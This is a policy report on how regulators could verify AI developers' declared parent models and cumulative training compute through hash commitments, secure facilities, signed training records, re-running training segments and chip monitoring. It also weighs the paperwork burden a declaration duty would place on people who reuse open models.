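A second test helps if its errors differ from the first one's. If it confirms 90 percent of the true matches and, by chance, 0.1 percent of the false ones, about 765 true matches would remain, and probably no false ones. But if both tests reacted to something that unrelated models can share, such as a training recipe, the second would repeat some of the first one's errors. If it confirmed a tenth of the false matches, 50 would remain, or about 6 percent of the remaining matches. Measuring the LayerNorm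 cosine in another layer of Solar would hardly have counted as a second test, because it could have repeated the same errors.

Checking declared parents involves far fewer comparisons, and the main risk to honest developers is then a missed match. Suppose 1,000 developers each declare one parent and 50 of the declarations are false. A test that finds 85 percent of related pairs would fail to confirm about 143 of the 950 true declarations, along with nearly all of the 50 false ones. Almost three quarters of the developers under suspicion would have told the truth. Weight comparisons have done better than 85 percent on declared parents in published tests, but officials who had only a model's answers might not.

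### What officials should do with a match

Officials should use a match to open an inquiry. They could first repeat the comparison with the two models' known relatives, in case the models are siblings. They could then ask the developer privately for an explanation. The developer might have listed the wrong version of the parent, or licensed a component from a company that had used the other model. Training records and early checkpoints would help distinguish these cases from concealment. Zhang and Goldstein say their program can provide evidence but "is not designed to make direct accusations against any entity".

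The inspectors should also run the tests themselves. *SELF* (2025) reports that a dishonest accuser can make some fingerprints of unrelated models match. Even an honest rival may have picked the most damaging of several scores.

Privacy matters at this stage because a public accusation can do harm before anyone checks it. KoreaTechDesk reported that Upstage was preparing to list on the stock market when Ko posted the claim. The company could answer within a day because it had kept detailed records and had staff who could explain them. A small developer might have trained its model just as honestly but deleted the logs to save space, so officials should not treat missing records as proof that a match is right.

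## Checking models whose weights are secret

The models most likely to approach a compute limit are those whose weights developers guard most closely. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or train it further, so a company that gave them to a register would have to trust every official with access. A government that shared weights with a rival state would take the same risk. But the most reliable comparison tests require both models' weights, so officials need ways to check weights they never receive.

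*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how two states that distrust each other might check models whose weights are secret. Inspectors would check that declarations are accurate, including that each model was "generated as claimed", and that nobody had used AI chips on a large scale without declaring it. Nuclear inspectors face the same two problems, correctness and completeness. Most of the available arrangements deal with correctness. They range from lodging a string of characters, which requires almost nothing of a developer, to admitting inspectors to its data centres.

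### Commitments that stay closed until a challenge

When a developer finishes a checkpoint, it can submit the file's hash to the register, which records the date. If officials later doubt a declaration, they ask the developer to produce the file at a place both sides trust, and recompute the hash there. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggested a similar method for whole training records.

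A match proves that the developer had this exact file by the date of the commitment. The developer may have had it for years before that, and the file may not be what the developer calls it, since even a file of random numbers has a hash. A developer could also lodge fifty commitments and later open whichever one supported its account. To prevent this, the register could require developers to describe each checkpoint when they lodge its commitment, and treat a commitment that the developer can't open as a false declaration.

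A long run may produce thousands of checkpoints, but the developer can commit to all of them with one string. It hashes the checkpoints, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single string is left. It can later prove that a particular checkpoint was in the set by revealing only about 10 other strings for a set of a thousand checkpoints, or about 20 for a million. *SciCheck* (2026), a method for checking researchers' training runs, uses this structure, called a Merkle tree. It chooses which parts to check using random numbers generated after the commitment, so nobody can know in advance which parts will be checked and prepare only those honestly.

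If the register keeps parents confidential, commitments to open models could still reveal them. Anyone can hash a public file, so an outsider who saw the register could recognise the hash and learn which model a company had started from. The usual remedy is to hash the file together with a secret random number, but then two developers who started from the same open model would lodge different hashes, and the register's staff could not tell that they should count that model only once. It is probably better to use plain hashes and show them only to the staff.

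A commitment also does not prove that a company's online service runs the registered model. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes secure hardware that hashes the weights when it starts up and signs the hash, so a regulator can check which model produced an answer.

### Comparison in a secure facility

Comparing secret weights means bringing them together without letting anyone take them. Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies and protects the chips so that it can trust the results. The developer's side controls everything that leaves, so that the weights stay secret. It can block radio signals, search people on their way out, and let through only an agreed amount of information.

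For a lineage check, the developer would load the new model and its declared parent. Inspectors would check both files against their commitments, and a program would compare the models and report only whether they matched. A yes or no for each of 1,000 reference models is 1,000 bits of information, while a model with 32 billion weights contains about 5 × 10^11 bits at the usual precision. Inspectors would have to run the full set of 1,000 comparisons some 500 million times to extract that much information.

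The reference library is a bigger risk. To find undeclared parents, it would need to include other companies' secret models, and a building holding several rivals' weights would be an obvious target for thieves. The facility could instead return the weights and keep only short summaries like those Spanner computes. Drafters would first need to know how much of a model someone could reconstruct from its summary.

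Confidential Computing, a security feature of some recent chips, could make a special building unnecessary. Each side supplies encrypted data, and the chip decrypts it only for a program that both have approved. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand attacks by a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology in 2024.

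A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of secure hardware to show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. *ZKPROV* (2025) includes a proof that a set of secret weight differences correctly describes the step from a base model to a derived one. That part would not prove descent by itself, because differences can be calculated between any two models of the same shape, even unrelated ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves the training steps themselves and reveals little beyond fingerprints, budgets and whether the run followed an agreed policy. It covers methods that train only a small part of a model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls such methods the natural starting point because the large base model stays fixed.

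Speed is the main obstacle to proving full training runs. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports that one existing system takes just under a second to prove each update of a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 32 billion weights would need up to 53 minutes per update, and a run of 143,000 updates, the number used to train Pythia, could take 14 years. These proofs also do not hide the training method, which is often a trade secret, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out.

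### Signed records made during training

Developers could use software that records each training job as it runs, instead of reconstructing the history afterwards. The software hashes the files that go into the job and the model that comes out, then signs the list of hashes. If the inputs include a starting checkpoint, the record identifies that parent model by its hash, as the proposed lineage form would.

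In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a platform that does this for every job it runs. Users upload data, a model and settings, but they cannot run their own code, so they have no opportunity to tamper with the record. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Hashing a very large model would take longer, but probably minutes at most. The limits on what users can do are a more serious drawback. The prototype handles only simple classification and regression tasks, and no leading laboratory would accept a platform that refused its code. The prototype also does not yet link one job's record to the next, which Vandendriessche and colleagues leave to future work.

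*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) links records by putting the hash of each input's record inside the signed record of the output, so a reader can trace a model back through its ancestors. The system stores the records in a log that users can add to but not delete from. The training code runs inside secure hardware, so developers can use their own software. In tests on fine-tuning two small language models, the system added less than 8 percent to training time.

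Two gaps would matter for an agreement. The prototype's secure hardware protects the main processor, but support for AI chips, which do most of the computation in large runs, was still limited. Spoczynski and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from their analysis. That is reasonable for a company renting somebody else's computers, but under an agreement the party suspected of cheating may own the building where the computers are kept.

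A proposed internet standard shows how easily a chain of signatures can bypass lineage. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, describes signed records that run from training data through weights to each answer a model gives. Only the record for quantized copies names a source model. The record for a model's weights has no field for a parent or a merge, so a company could sign a complete set of records for a fine-tuned model without mentioning its base. Adding the field would be simple. But the company signs with its own keys, so the signature would prove only that the company had made the statement. (The document was an individual's draft, not an adopted standard, and it expired in October 2026.)

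### Re-running part of the training

Inspectors can test a training record by repeating some of the work. They take a checkpoint, train it on the data that the developer says came next, and see whether they arrive at the next checkpoint. Small random differences between chips usually prevent an exact match, so they measure

error = distance between the two end points / average distance moved

If the weights moved a distance of 10 in both runs and ended 0.1 apart, the error is 1 percent, and the record is probably true. An error of 60 percent would mean that something other than what the record describes had happened.

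Choi and colleagues extended this idea into a fuller set of checks. A developer would give inspectors a training transcript, consisting of its data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The order of the data would depend on a hash of the data itself, so that nobody could arrange the text to steer the weights towards a chosen result. Inspectors would also test each checkpoint for memorization. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on, and the effect fades gradually, so it should be strongest for the most recent text. When run on 1 percent of the data, the new tests took 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training, not counting any re-running.

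The memory test is particularly useful for finding undeclared parents. Suppose a developer trains openly for a while, swaps in a later checkpoint from a hidden run, and presents the two runs as one, which is called gluing. Every segment of the record except one is genuine. If there are 200 segments and inspectors re-run 10 at random, they have a 95 percent chance of missing the false one. When Choi and colleagues simulated gluing with GPT-2, a small language model, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the text before it. A developer could hide the jump by inventing checkpoints in between, but in the simulation these failed the memory test because nobody had trained them.

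The method can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, an important part of post-training, because the data does not exist until the model generates it. Models already in circulation often lack the necessary records, as Thakur and Khoury note, so a register would have to accept older models as starting points and estimate their compute.

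Baker and colleagues also describe an attack that uses dishonest code. A program that looks like training could overwrite the weights with numbers hidden in the supposed training data. A developer could use this to bring in an entire undeclared parent, and the segment would still re-run perfectly. Inspectors would therefore have to check that the code performs ordinary training. Baker and colleagues list many such checks but say it is unclear which would be enough.

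More recent methods need less storage and computation to keep and check the records. *SciCheck* lets researchers delete most checkpoints after each pass through the data and keep only the segments drawn for checking. Liu and Sharma record a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and sign the records in a chain. During training, their software repeats a random 1 percent of the updates. Inspectors can check the finished record on an ordinary processor. The method reliably detected added data, which the memory tests cannot do.

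For a model with 2 billion weights on two chips, this made training at most 19 percent slower and used at most 11 percent more memory. A 19 percent slowdown would have extended the 47-day training of Olmo 3's base model to about 56 days, but nobody has shown that the figure holds for larger models. In practice, the method's security also depends on a disguised program that the developer runs but supposedly can't alter. The record starts from a state that the inspectors already have. If that state is a trained checkpoint, they need a separate record of how its developer made it.

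### Inspectors on site

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of development, but argued that physical access can often substitute for them. For example, inspectors can count chips and install cameras instead of waiting for chips that reliably report their own location.

The same substitution would work for lineage. The MIRI draft already lets its agency ask for checkpoints. Inspectors in the data centre could pick checkpoints from the company's storage, hash them, compare them with the declared parents, and watch the developer re-run a segment. They could also use the name of a starting file to trace it to the job that created it, which they could not do with a hash.

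This provides the strongest evidence about the models that inspectors examine, but they can examine only the machines that the company shows them. They would also re-run training on chips that the other side controls and may have altered. Moving the work to a facility that both sides trust would help, though Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". The main danger for the developer is that an inspector steals the weights. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors have worked with host-country escorts for decades.

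Staff are another source of evidence, and using it requires little new technology. Baker and colleagues suggest confidentially showing employees some of what their employer has declared and giving them regular chances to talk to inspectors in person. An engineer who had loaded a checkpoint would notice that it was missing from the list of parent models. This works less well if a company tells only a few trusted people about an undeclared parent, or if AI systems do so much of the work that few people need to know about it.

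### One seed, two branches and a merge

A simple example shows what commitments can do without the other methods. A developer trains seed S with 6 × 10^23 FLOP, then trains two branches from it, A and B, with another 10^23 FLOP each. It lodges a commitment to each model when that model's training finishes, then registers M as a plain average of A and B, with a total of 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

When officials challenge the declaration, the developer opens all four files in a secure facility. Inspectors check the hashes, recompute the average of A and B, and compare the result with M. If the developer has declared the exact procedure, including the rounding, the result should be identical to M.

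| What the developer falsely claims | What really happened | Do the opened commitments expose it? | What else could |
|---|---|---|---|
| This file is A | The developer substituted another file | Yes | |
| M is the average of A and B | M also contains a third branch, C | Yes, when inspectors repeat the merge | |
| A is a single trained branch | The developer mixed C into A before lodging it | No | Tests on A's training record |
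| A came directly from S | An unregistered checkpoint, X, came between them | No | Tests on A's training record |
| S started from random weights | S started from another company's model | No | S's training record, or a comparison if the library has that model |
| A and B were the only branches | C went into an unregistered model | No | Chip monitoring or staff |

The third row describes the easiest way around the second. If the developer averages A with C and submits the result as "A", inspectors who repeat the final merge will get M exactly, but C's 10^23 FLOP will still be missing from the total. A training record would probably expose this, because the step from the real A to the mixed one is not training and would look like two separate runs joined together.

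Commitments therefore prove that the declared merge gives M, but not that the ingredients are what the developer says they are. They are still useful, because without them a developer facing a challenge could invent A and B afterwards. For example, the developer could add the same numbers to one copy of M and subtract them from another, and the average of the two would be exactly M.

### Models that nobody recorded

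A signature protects a record from later changes, but it cannot show that the author made a record for every model.

It would help to require a declared training history for any model in large-scale use, which is one of the checks that Baker and colleagues list. If that history had to lead back, step by step, to random weights or a registered parent, a developer who left out an ancestor would have to fake the missing steps, and inspectors know how to look for fakes. The rule would not reveal a secret model with no registered descendants. Such a model would not affect any registered model's total, but the company could still break the agreement by using it internally or distilling it.

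Finding a model whose weights are secret requires monitoring chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on compute figures that companies report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check that companies have disclosed every relevant run.

Inspectors could add up the chip time that a company's declared work should have taken and compare it with how hard its chips had been running, estimated from their electricity use. At the speed in the European Commission's example, 5,000 H100 chips running for 90 days would perform about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the inspectors' estimate were uncertain by 5 percent, they could miss 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than seed S took and nearly a full run at the MIRI draft's limit. Baker and colleagues accept that methods like this suit only agreements that can tolerate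 a fairly wide margin of error. They also warn that a company could hide a run by exaggerating how much computing its declared work took.

Chip time also does not reveal a parent model that somebody else trained, but monitoring a cluster's data connections might. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture and process this traffic for later verification. A model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes. If it arrived over the network, inspectors could ask the company to explain the transfer. They would miss a file that was already on the cluster when monitoring began or that somebody carried in on a drive. Encrypted traffic would be of little use to them unless the company shared the key.

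The most complete solution would be for the chips to sign a record of all their work, with protected software that prevents the owner from deleting or omitting records. Baker and colleagues outline how this might work, but say that insecure chips already in use might have to be replaced. Ansari cites an estimate that building governance features into chips would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four years. An agreement signed before then would have to rely on cruder measurements, inspectors and staff.

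These methods apply only to chips that inspectors know about. For the rest, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. That would be easier for new chips than for chips that companies have already bought.

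## What the duty would cost people who reuse models

A duty to declare parent models could apply to anyone who fine-tunes a model on a home computer, whereas inspections of data centres would affect only a few large companies. Hugging Face held almost 3.3 million models in late November 2026, according to Ritch. For *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected the site's records in February of that year and found a usable parent for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models, or 29 percent. Most of these were adapters (270,177) and fine-tuned models (243,502), followed by quantized copies (124,908), and only 14,455 were merges.

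### Who reuses models

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's download logs to measure whose models people choose. Companies' models made up 69 percent of downloads up to 2022 but 37 percent in 2025, when models from unaffiliated individuals made up 39 percent. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models, for instance by quantizing them, accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads. These figures probably understate commercial reuse, since a company that builds its product on an open model may never upload the result.

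What each group would have to do under the proposed form varies a good deal:

| Who | Typical reuse | What they would declare | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Trains an adapter or merges downloaded models | One or a few parents | A stranger's model may have no known history |
| Repackager | Quantizes many popular models | One parent each, and a fingerprint for every file | Volume |
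| Academic researcher | Fine-tunes dozens of variants for an experiment | One parent for each variant | Whether discarded variants count |
| Start-up | Trains an open model further and sells access to it | The parent and the compute added | Customers and rivals may learn what the parent was |
| Large company | Trains its own seeds and branches, then merges them | Seeds, branches and planned merges | Secrecy and delay |

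Most of these people would have only a short history to declare. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Of the 191,072 with a recorded fine-tuning parent, only about 21 percent had a recorded grandparent and 6 percent a great-grandparent, though a few lineages were nearly 40 generations deep. In Wei and colleagues' later data, fewer than 5 percent of derived models had recorded descendants. A mistake in declaring any of the others would affect only that model.

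### Paperwork

Nobody seems to have timed how long a lineage declaration takes. If it took ten minutes, an individual would hardly notice, but declaring the roughly 650,000 derived models that Wei and colleagues classified would have taken about 109,000 hours, or some 60 years of full-time work. Almost all of that time would have gone into declaring models far too small to matter to a compute limit. Fine-tuning all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens takes about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/2,000 of the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft starts to require reports.

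People also avoid paperwork when they can. Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card was about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30 percent of derived models had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Bin Adil and Aamir report that Hugging Face once ran a volunteer drive to fill in missing metadata by hand. A long form that people had to fill in themselves would probably get many careless answers.

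### Ancestors that nobody can identify

Asking only for direct parents saves the most work when people merge models repeatedly. Suppose people merge 32 models in pairs, merge the 16 results in pairs, and carry on until one model is left. After five generations, the final model has 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 62 ancestors. The person who makes the last merge has to name only its two parents if they are already in the register, but has to find out about all 62 ancestors if nobody has registered anything, and strangers may have made most of them.

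The saving depends on everyone else's declarations being right. In the example with 31 merges, if each person has a 99 percent chance of naming both parents correctly, the chance that the whole history is correct is 0.99^31, or 73 percent. At 90 percent each, it falls to about 4 percent. Omissions near the end hide the most ancestors. Leaving out one of the final model's two parents hides 31 ancestors, while leaving out one of the original 32 models hides only that one.

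Research on licences suggests how gaps like these spread. Many licences set conditions that should carry over to anything built from the model, such as a ban on commercial use. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15 percent of 320,065 parent-child links, usually to a less restrictive one, though some of those changes may have been lawful. Ajibode and colleagues judged about 35 percent of the licence patterns they traced to be incompatible, most often because a descendant of a non-commercial model had a commercial licence.

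In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed licences through 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that used the model. In 62 percent of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. When the dataset had no licence, the model still had one 89 percent of the time, which hid the gap from anyone checking only the model. For example, 1,656 applications use the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, whose licence label suggests that anyone may reuse it freely, but nine of its 21 declared datasets have no licence. Where all three had licences, permissive terms reached the application in 95 percent of cases, but no type of restrictive licence did so in more than 7 percent.

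A parent's name could disappear in much the same way. One person leaves the entry blank, the next assumes that the model started from random weights, and everyone after that sees a history that looks complete. The comparison is imperfect because developers may drop a licence when they dislike its terms, and a parent's name imposes none. Jewitt and colleagues could also study only models that name their training data, about 7 percent of those on Hugging Face.

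Some people will know a model's history and still be unsure what to declare. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the range of possible derivative works is much broader for open-weight foundation models than for ordinary software, where terms such as "modification" and "linking" are fairly well defined. A fixed list of relations, like the one in the proposed form, would remove some of this uncertainty.

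### When a parent's declaration is false

Suppose a start-up fine-tunes a model whose register entry gives a total of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. A year later, inspectors discover that the original model's owner left out one of the models it was built from, and that the real total was 1.2 × 10^24. If the limit is 10^24, the start-up's product has been illegal since the day it was finished, even though the start-up told the truth. Officials could excuse the start-up from a fine, but if they enforced the limit, it would still lose the product.

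No such duty exists yet, so there is no direct evidence on how often this would happen. Jewitt and colleagues describe a loose parallel in copyright. The Books3 dataset contained 196,640 pirated books but circulated under a permissive licence, and several companies trained models on it. In a lawsuit over pirated books, a US court ruled that training on them was fair use but acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Jewitt and colleagues warn that developers of applications further down the chain could also face takedowns or have to change their licences. But Anthropic's settlement concerned copies it had acquired itself, so the case is weak evidence that someone who unknowingly built on another company's model would be liable.

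A start-up could ask the parent model's owner to guarantee the declaration in a contract, but it would have nobody to negotiate with if it had downloaded the model from an anonymous account. Companies already have to arrange some exchanges of information about models themselves. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's note, explains that the AI Act does not require people who modify a model to tell its original developer anything, so a developer who needs that information has to get it another way.

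### Business secrets and a parent's nationality

A declaration can reveal commercial choices that some companies would rather keep private, as Cursor's silence about the base of Composer 2 suggests. Longpre and colleagues found that developers in general have become more guarded, with models that have published training data falling from 79 percent of downloads in 2022 to about 39 percent in 2025. This is only indirect evidence that companies would object to naming a parent model, because a company can name the parent and still hide its training data.

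The parent's country of origin can make the choice more sensitive. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads of models released in the year to August 2025, and American developers for 15.8 percent. Many companies outside China would therefore have to declare a Chinese parent. With Washington threatening sanctions over distillation, a company might fear that even lawful use of an open Chinese model would attract attention or put off government customers.

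Nobody seems to have measured how much business developers lose by making such a declaration. Naver's elimination from the Korean contest is little evidence of such a loss, because the ministry's technical objection would have applied equally to an American encoder.

### Waiting to merge

Advance notice would affect fewer people, because few of those who reuse models merge them. Merged models accounted for 1.3 percent of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, down from 3.8 percent in 2023, according to Longpre and colleagues. For those who do merge, the wait could be much longer than the work. A 14-day notice period, for example, is about 2,000 times as long as a ten-minute merge. No study seems to have estimated the effects of such a delay, but a hobbyist who had to wait two weeks to try each combination would probably give up. This is another reason to require notice only when the combined total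 could approach the limit.

### Objections from open-source developers

Open-source groups do not seem to have commented on a lineage register, but they said a good deal about similar duties while the EU was writing its AI rules. Six organisations, including GitHub, Hugging Face and the open-model developer EleutherAI, signed *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. They asked lawmakers to "set proportional requirements" for foundation models and to treat models differently depending on how they are developed, including as open source.

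In its comments on the third draft of the Code of Practice, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, the company recalled its argument that some requirements for open models without systemic risk were redundant and could add "an additional administrative burden". It was satisfied on this point because the new draft exempted those models from the proposed format. Its comments on the first draft, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), described a community that ranges from large organisations to small businesses, volunteers and independent researchers, and probably only the large organisations have compliance departments.

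Stability AI argued in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* that fine-tuning can greatly improve a model "without requiring extensive research or computing", so that ordinary developers can build safer and more effective models. The company makes open image models, so it had an interest in the outcome.

The complaint about redundancy is fair when a model's page already names its parent. The register's software could copy that entry so the owner would not have to retype it. The register would still add something, because nobody checks what the page says.

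The EU's drafting shows that officials can lighten a duty to keep it proportionate. In its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the EU AI Office wanted a test that developers could easily check, to limit the burden on "the many entities" that would have to work out whether the rules applied to them. Its draft presumed that a model that generates text or images was general-purpose if its training used more than 10^22 FLOP, and the final guidelines raised the threshold to 10^23. The final text also dropped a requirement for separate documents for some later versions of a company's own model, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

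If a little fine-tuning can greatly improve a model, as Stability AI argues, then a rule that discourages fine-tuning does real harm. But compute is then a poor measure of what a fine-tuner has added, and officials who ignore every small step could miss some important ones.

Hugging Face supported some disclosure. In the same comments on the third draft, it regretted that companies would no longer have to tell downstream developers what was in their training data. People who reuse models would benefit from knowing more about the parent models, so a register that gave them useful information might face less opposition than one that only collected it.

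### A compute floor

Exempting small models would cut the cost most, and the saving depends on where drafters set the threshold. The table below draws on Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI's separate list of large models, and Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The figure for 10^24 comes from the MIRI draft.

| Training compute above | Models counted in 2025 | Forecast |
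|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 (Epoch AI) | None given |
| 10^24 FLOP | 50 to 100 (Scher and colleagues) | None given |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 (Epoch AI) | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 (Kumar and Manning) | About 30 by the start of 2027 (Epoch AI); 45 to 148 by the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) |

Both forecasts date from spring 2025. If Epoch AI's middle forecast was right, about 30 models have passed 10^26 FLOP by now, though its low and high scenarios were about 10 and 80. These numbers are manageable for a register, but they exclude fine-tuned versions of the models.

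The duty would cover those versions again if drafters applied the floor to cumulative compute. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so any adapter made for it would exceed every threshold in the table except the last. If the floor applied only to the compute added at each step, nearly all hobbyists would be exempt. Someone fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights would have to train it on about 200 billion tokens to reach even 10^22 FLOP.

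A floor on each step has a serious weakness, because compute below the floor can add up. Suppose the floor is 10^22 FLOP and 100 people each train a copy of a registered seed with 9 × 10^21 FLOP. None of them has to register. If someone merges the 100 models, 9 × 10^23 FLOP will be missing from the total. One developer could leave out the same amount by training a single model in 100 steps of that size.

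It would be better to apply the floor to all the unregistered compute used since the last registered ancestors. The person who merged the 100 models would then have to register the result and declare what went into it, while someone merging three ordinary adapters would still be far below the floor. But whoever crosses the floor would also have to do the reporting for the small unregistered parent models, and may have no way to find out how much compute they took.

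### Automatic entries and unknown parents

Software could fill in much of the form, including the fingerprints of the parent files it loads. Merging and quantizing tools may be the best place to start. Laufer and colleagues found the "automatically generated" wording on the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters but not on those of merges or quantized copies, and they suspect the difference comes from the tools people used.

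For models that already exist, software can suggest entries for the owner to confirm. Ajibode and colleagues' program identified a model's type correctly 97.7 percent of the time from its configuration file and tags, and they propose offering such suggestions when people upload models. Identifying the exact parent is harder than identifying the type. Owners might also accept a wrong suggestion without reading it, so the register should show which entries began as software suggestions.

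A category for unknown parents would let people admit what they don't know, but it would also let a dishonest developer hide a large parent. Officials could reduce the temptation by assuming that an unknown parent was trained with the most compute plausible for a model of its size. This would be harsh on someone who had innocently downloaded an obscure model, but only if the total compute came near the limit.

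Jewitt and colleagues' findings suggest that the register should also carry the "unknown" mark forward to every descendant until somebody resolves it. Otherwise, a gap could disappear from the record in one step, as it did with licences. The register's staff could resolve some of the unknowns themselves. In the licence study, a tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5 percent of the cases where a model trained on unlicensed data had a definite licence. Model reuse is also concentrated on a few popular parents, so researching a short list of them could spare thousands of people the same search.

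### Honest mistakes, secrecy and older models

Bin Adil and Aamir designed their comparison tool on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed match. Drafters could apply the same principle to penalties. A developer that named the file it had loaded, and corrected the entry on learning of a mistake, would not be fined for the parent owner's errors. But developers would then have less reason to look closely at a parent that seemed too good for its declared compute. Officials could require large companies, which can afford to check, to compare the parent's weights with those of known models before they qualify for this protection.

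Confidential filing would ease worries about business secrets and a parent model's nationality, but it would remove the outside scrutiny described earlier. It would also hide how much compute the parents took, which anyone planning a merge needs to know. The register's software could instead report only whether the planned model would stay within the limit. A competitor could still work out the parents' compute by submitting repeated queries with slightly different amounts of added compute, so officials would have to restrict the number of queries.

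Exempting older models would spare their owners from reconstructing records that may no longer exist. McKernon and colleagues, writing in September 2024, proposed setting the threshold for their register above the models already deployed. The same threshold in a lineage register would exempt Llama 3.1 405B, which was released that July and can still be built on. If its compute then counted as zero, a developer could build on 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of somebody else's training and declare only the compute it added.

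Drafters would also have to decide when a modified old model becomes a new one. The AI Act does not clearly settle whether modifying an older model ends its grace period, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025). Drafters of a lineage register could avoid the question by excusing the old model's owner from filing while still counting the model's compute in the totals of models built from it.

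The register's staff would then have to estimate the missing figures, sometimes roughly. When developers publish too little about a model's training, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's test scores. In its checks, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An old parent entered at 6 × 10^23 FLOP might have taken from about 2.7 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^24, so a developer who built on it could not be sure of staying within a limit of 10^24.
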